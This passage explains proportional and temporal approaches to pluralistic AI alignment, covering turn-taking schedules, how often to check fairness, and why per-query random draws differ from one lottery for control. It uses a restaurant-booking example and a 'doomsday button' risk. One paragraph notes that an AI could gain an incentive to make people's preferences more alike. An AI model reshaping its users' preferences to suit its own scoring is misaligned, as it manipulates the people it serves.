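In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) make the proposal closest to time-sharing, *temporal pluralism*, in which an AI reflects different people's values at different times. They relate this to *distributional pluralism*, which requires a language model to give each answer as often as a reference population would. A group that makes up 40% of the population would then get 40% of the answers on average. But some moments matter more than others, and an AI may have to plan ahead to serve someone later, so they suggest that a more structured approach, such as turn-taking, may be necessary.

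One example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the designer counts how often each friend has had their preferred food so far. The assistant's score is the product of all these counts. If each friend gets two of the first ten dinners and four of the first twenty, the score is 2⁵ × 4⁵ = 32,768. If the first ten are split 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and the next ten even out the totals, each friend still ends with four, but the score is only 18 × 1,024 = 18,432. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the shares close to equal throughout.

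The designer chooses how often to check fairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), the source of the framework, distinguishes between judging it only at the end, at regular intervals or at every moment. Checking at every moment can be too strict. After the first dinner, at least three of the friends will have had nothing they like (four if no two share a taste), so the product is zero whatever the assistant books.

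An AI that takes turns has to remember whom it has already served. Klassen and colleagues report that a learning method with an explicit memory can handle some kinds of fairness over time, but say more work is needed. They also warn that people's preferences can change, partly because of what the AI does. Since similar preferences are easier to satisfy, the AI could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike.

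### A fresh draw for every query

A language model can draw lots separately for each answer without remembering earlier draws, and over many unrelated queries each party's share of the answers will approach its proportional weight. But this differs in several ways from holding a single draw to decide which party controls the system.

As with lottery voting, separate draws can give results that don't fit together. Suppose the trustee asks a 60/40 model five questions about the same project: where to build, how large the building should be, whom to hire, what to buy and how to advertise. If each answer comes from a separate draw, the trust could end up with a building designed as a clinic and a staff of teachers. The chance that all five answers serve the same principal is only about 9%.

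Fresh draws also let users try again, as losers could under lottery voting. If Ben keeps asking what to fund, he has a 92% chance of seeing "schools" within five tries. Ana can do the same for clinics, so whoever controls the questions largely controls the answer. The operator could prevent this by drawing once for each decision and storing the result.

Rare but dangerous options are a more serious problem. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with 0.1% credence under which the agent should press a "doomsday button", such as one that shuts down the internet forever. If the agent draws lots once to decide which theory controls it, this theory has a 0.1% chance of being chosen. If the agent draws before every action, the chance that the theory is chosen at least once reaches 63% after a thousand actions, and once is enough for the button to be pressed. A proportional language model that only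 answers questions is less exposed because a person can ignore a bad answer, but a model that acts on its own choices runs the same risk as the agent.

Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that a single draw would solve this in practice, because many teams may deploy many agents, each with its own draw. A single draw also wouldn't settle the matter permanently if the weights change, as they often do. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) treats such change as a central problem for language models, noting that answers that reflect a population's range of values today may not do so later, and that a standard that suits one group of evaluators may not suit another. A developer can retrain a proportional model from 60/40 to 45/55, and its next answers will follow the new weights. After a lottery for control, the same change requires either another draw, which gives the theory that favours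 the button another chance, or leaving in charge a winner drawn under weights that nobody holds any more.
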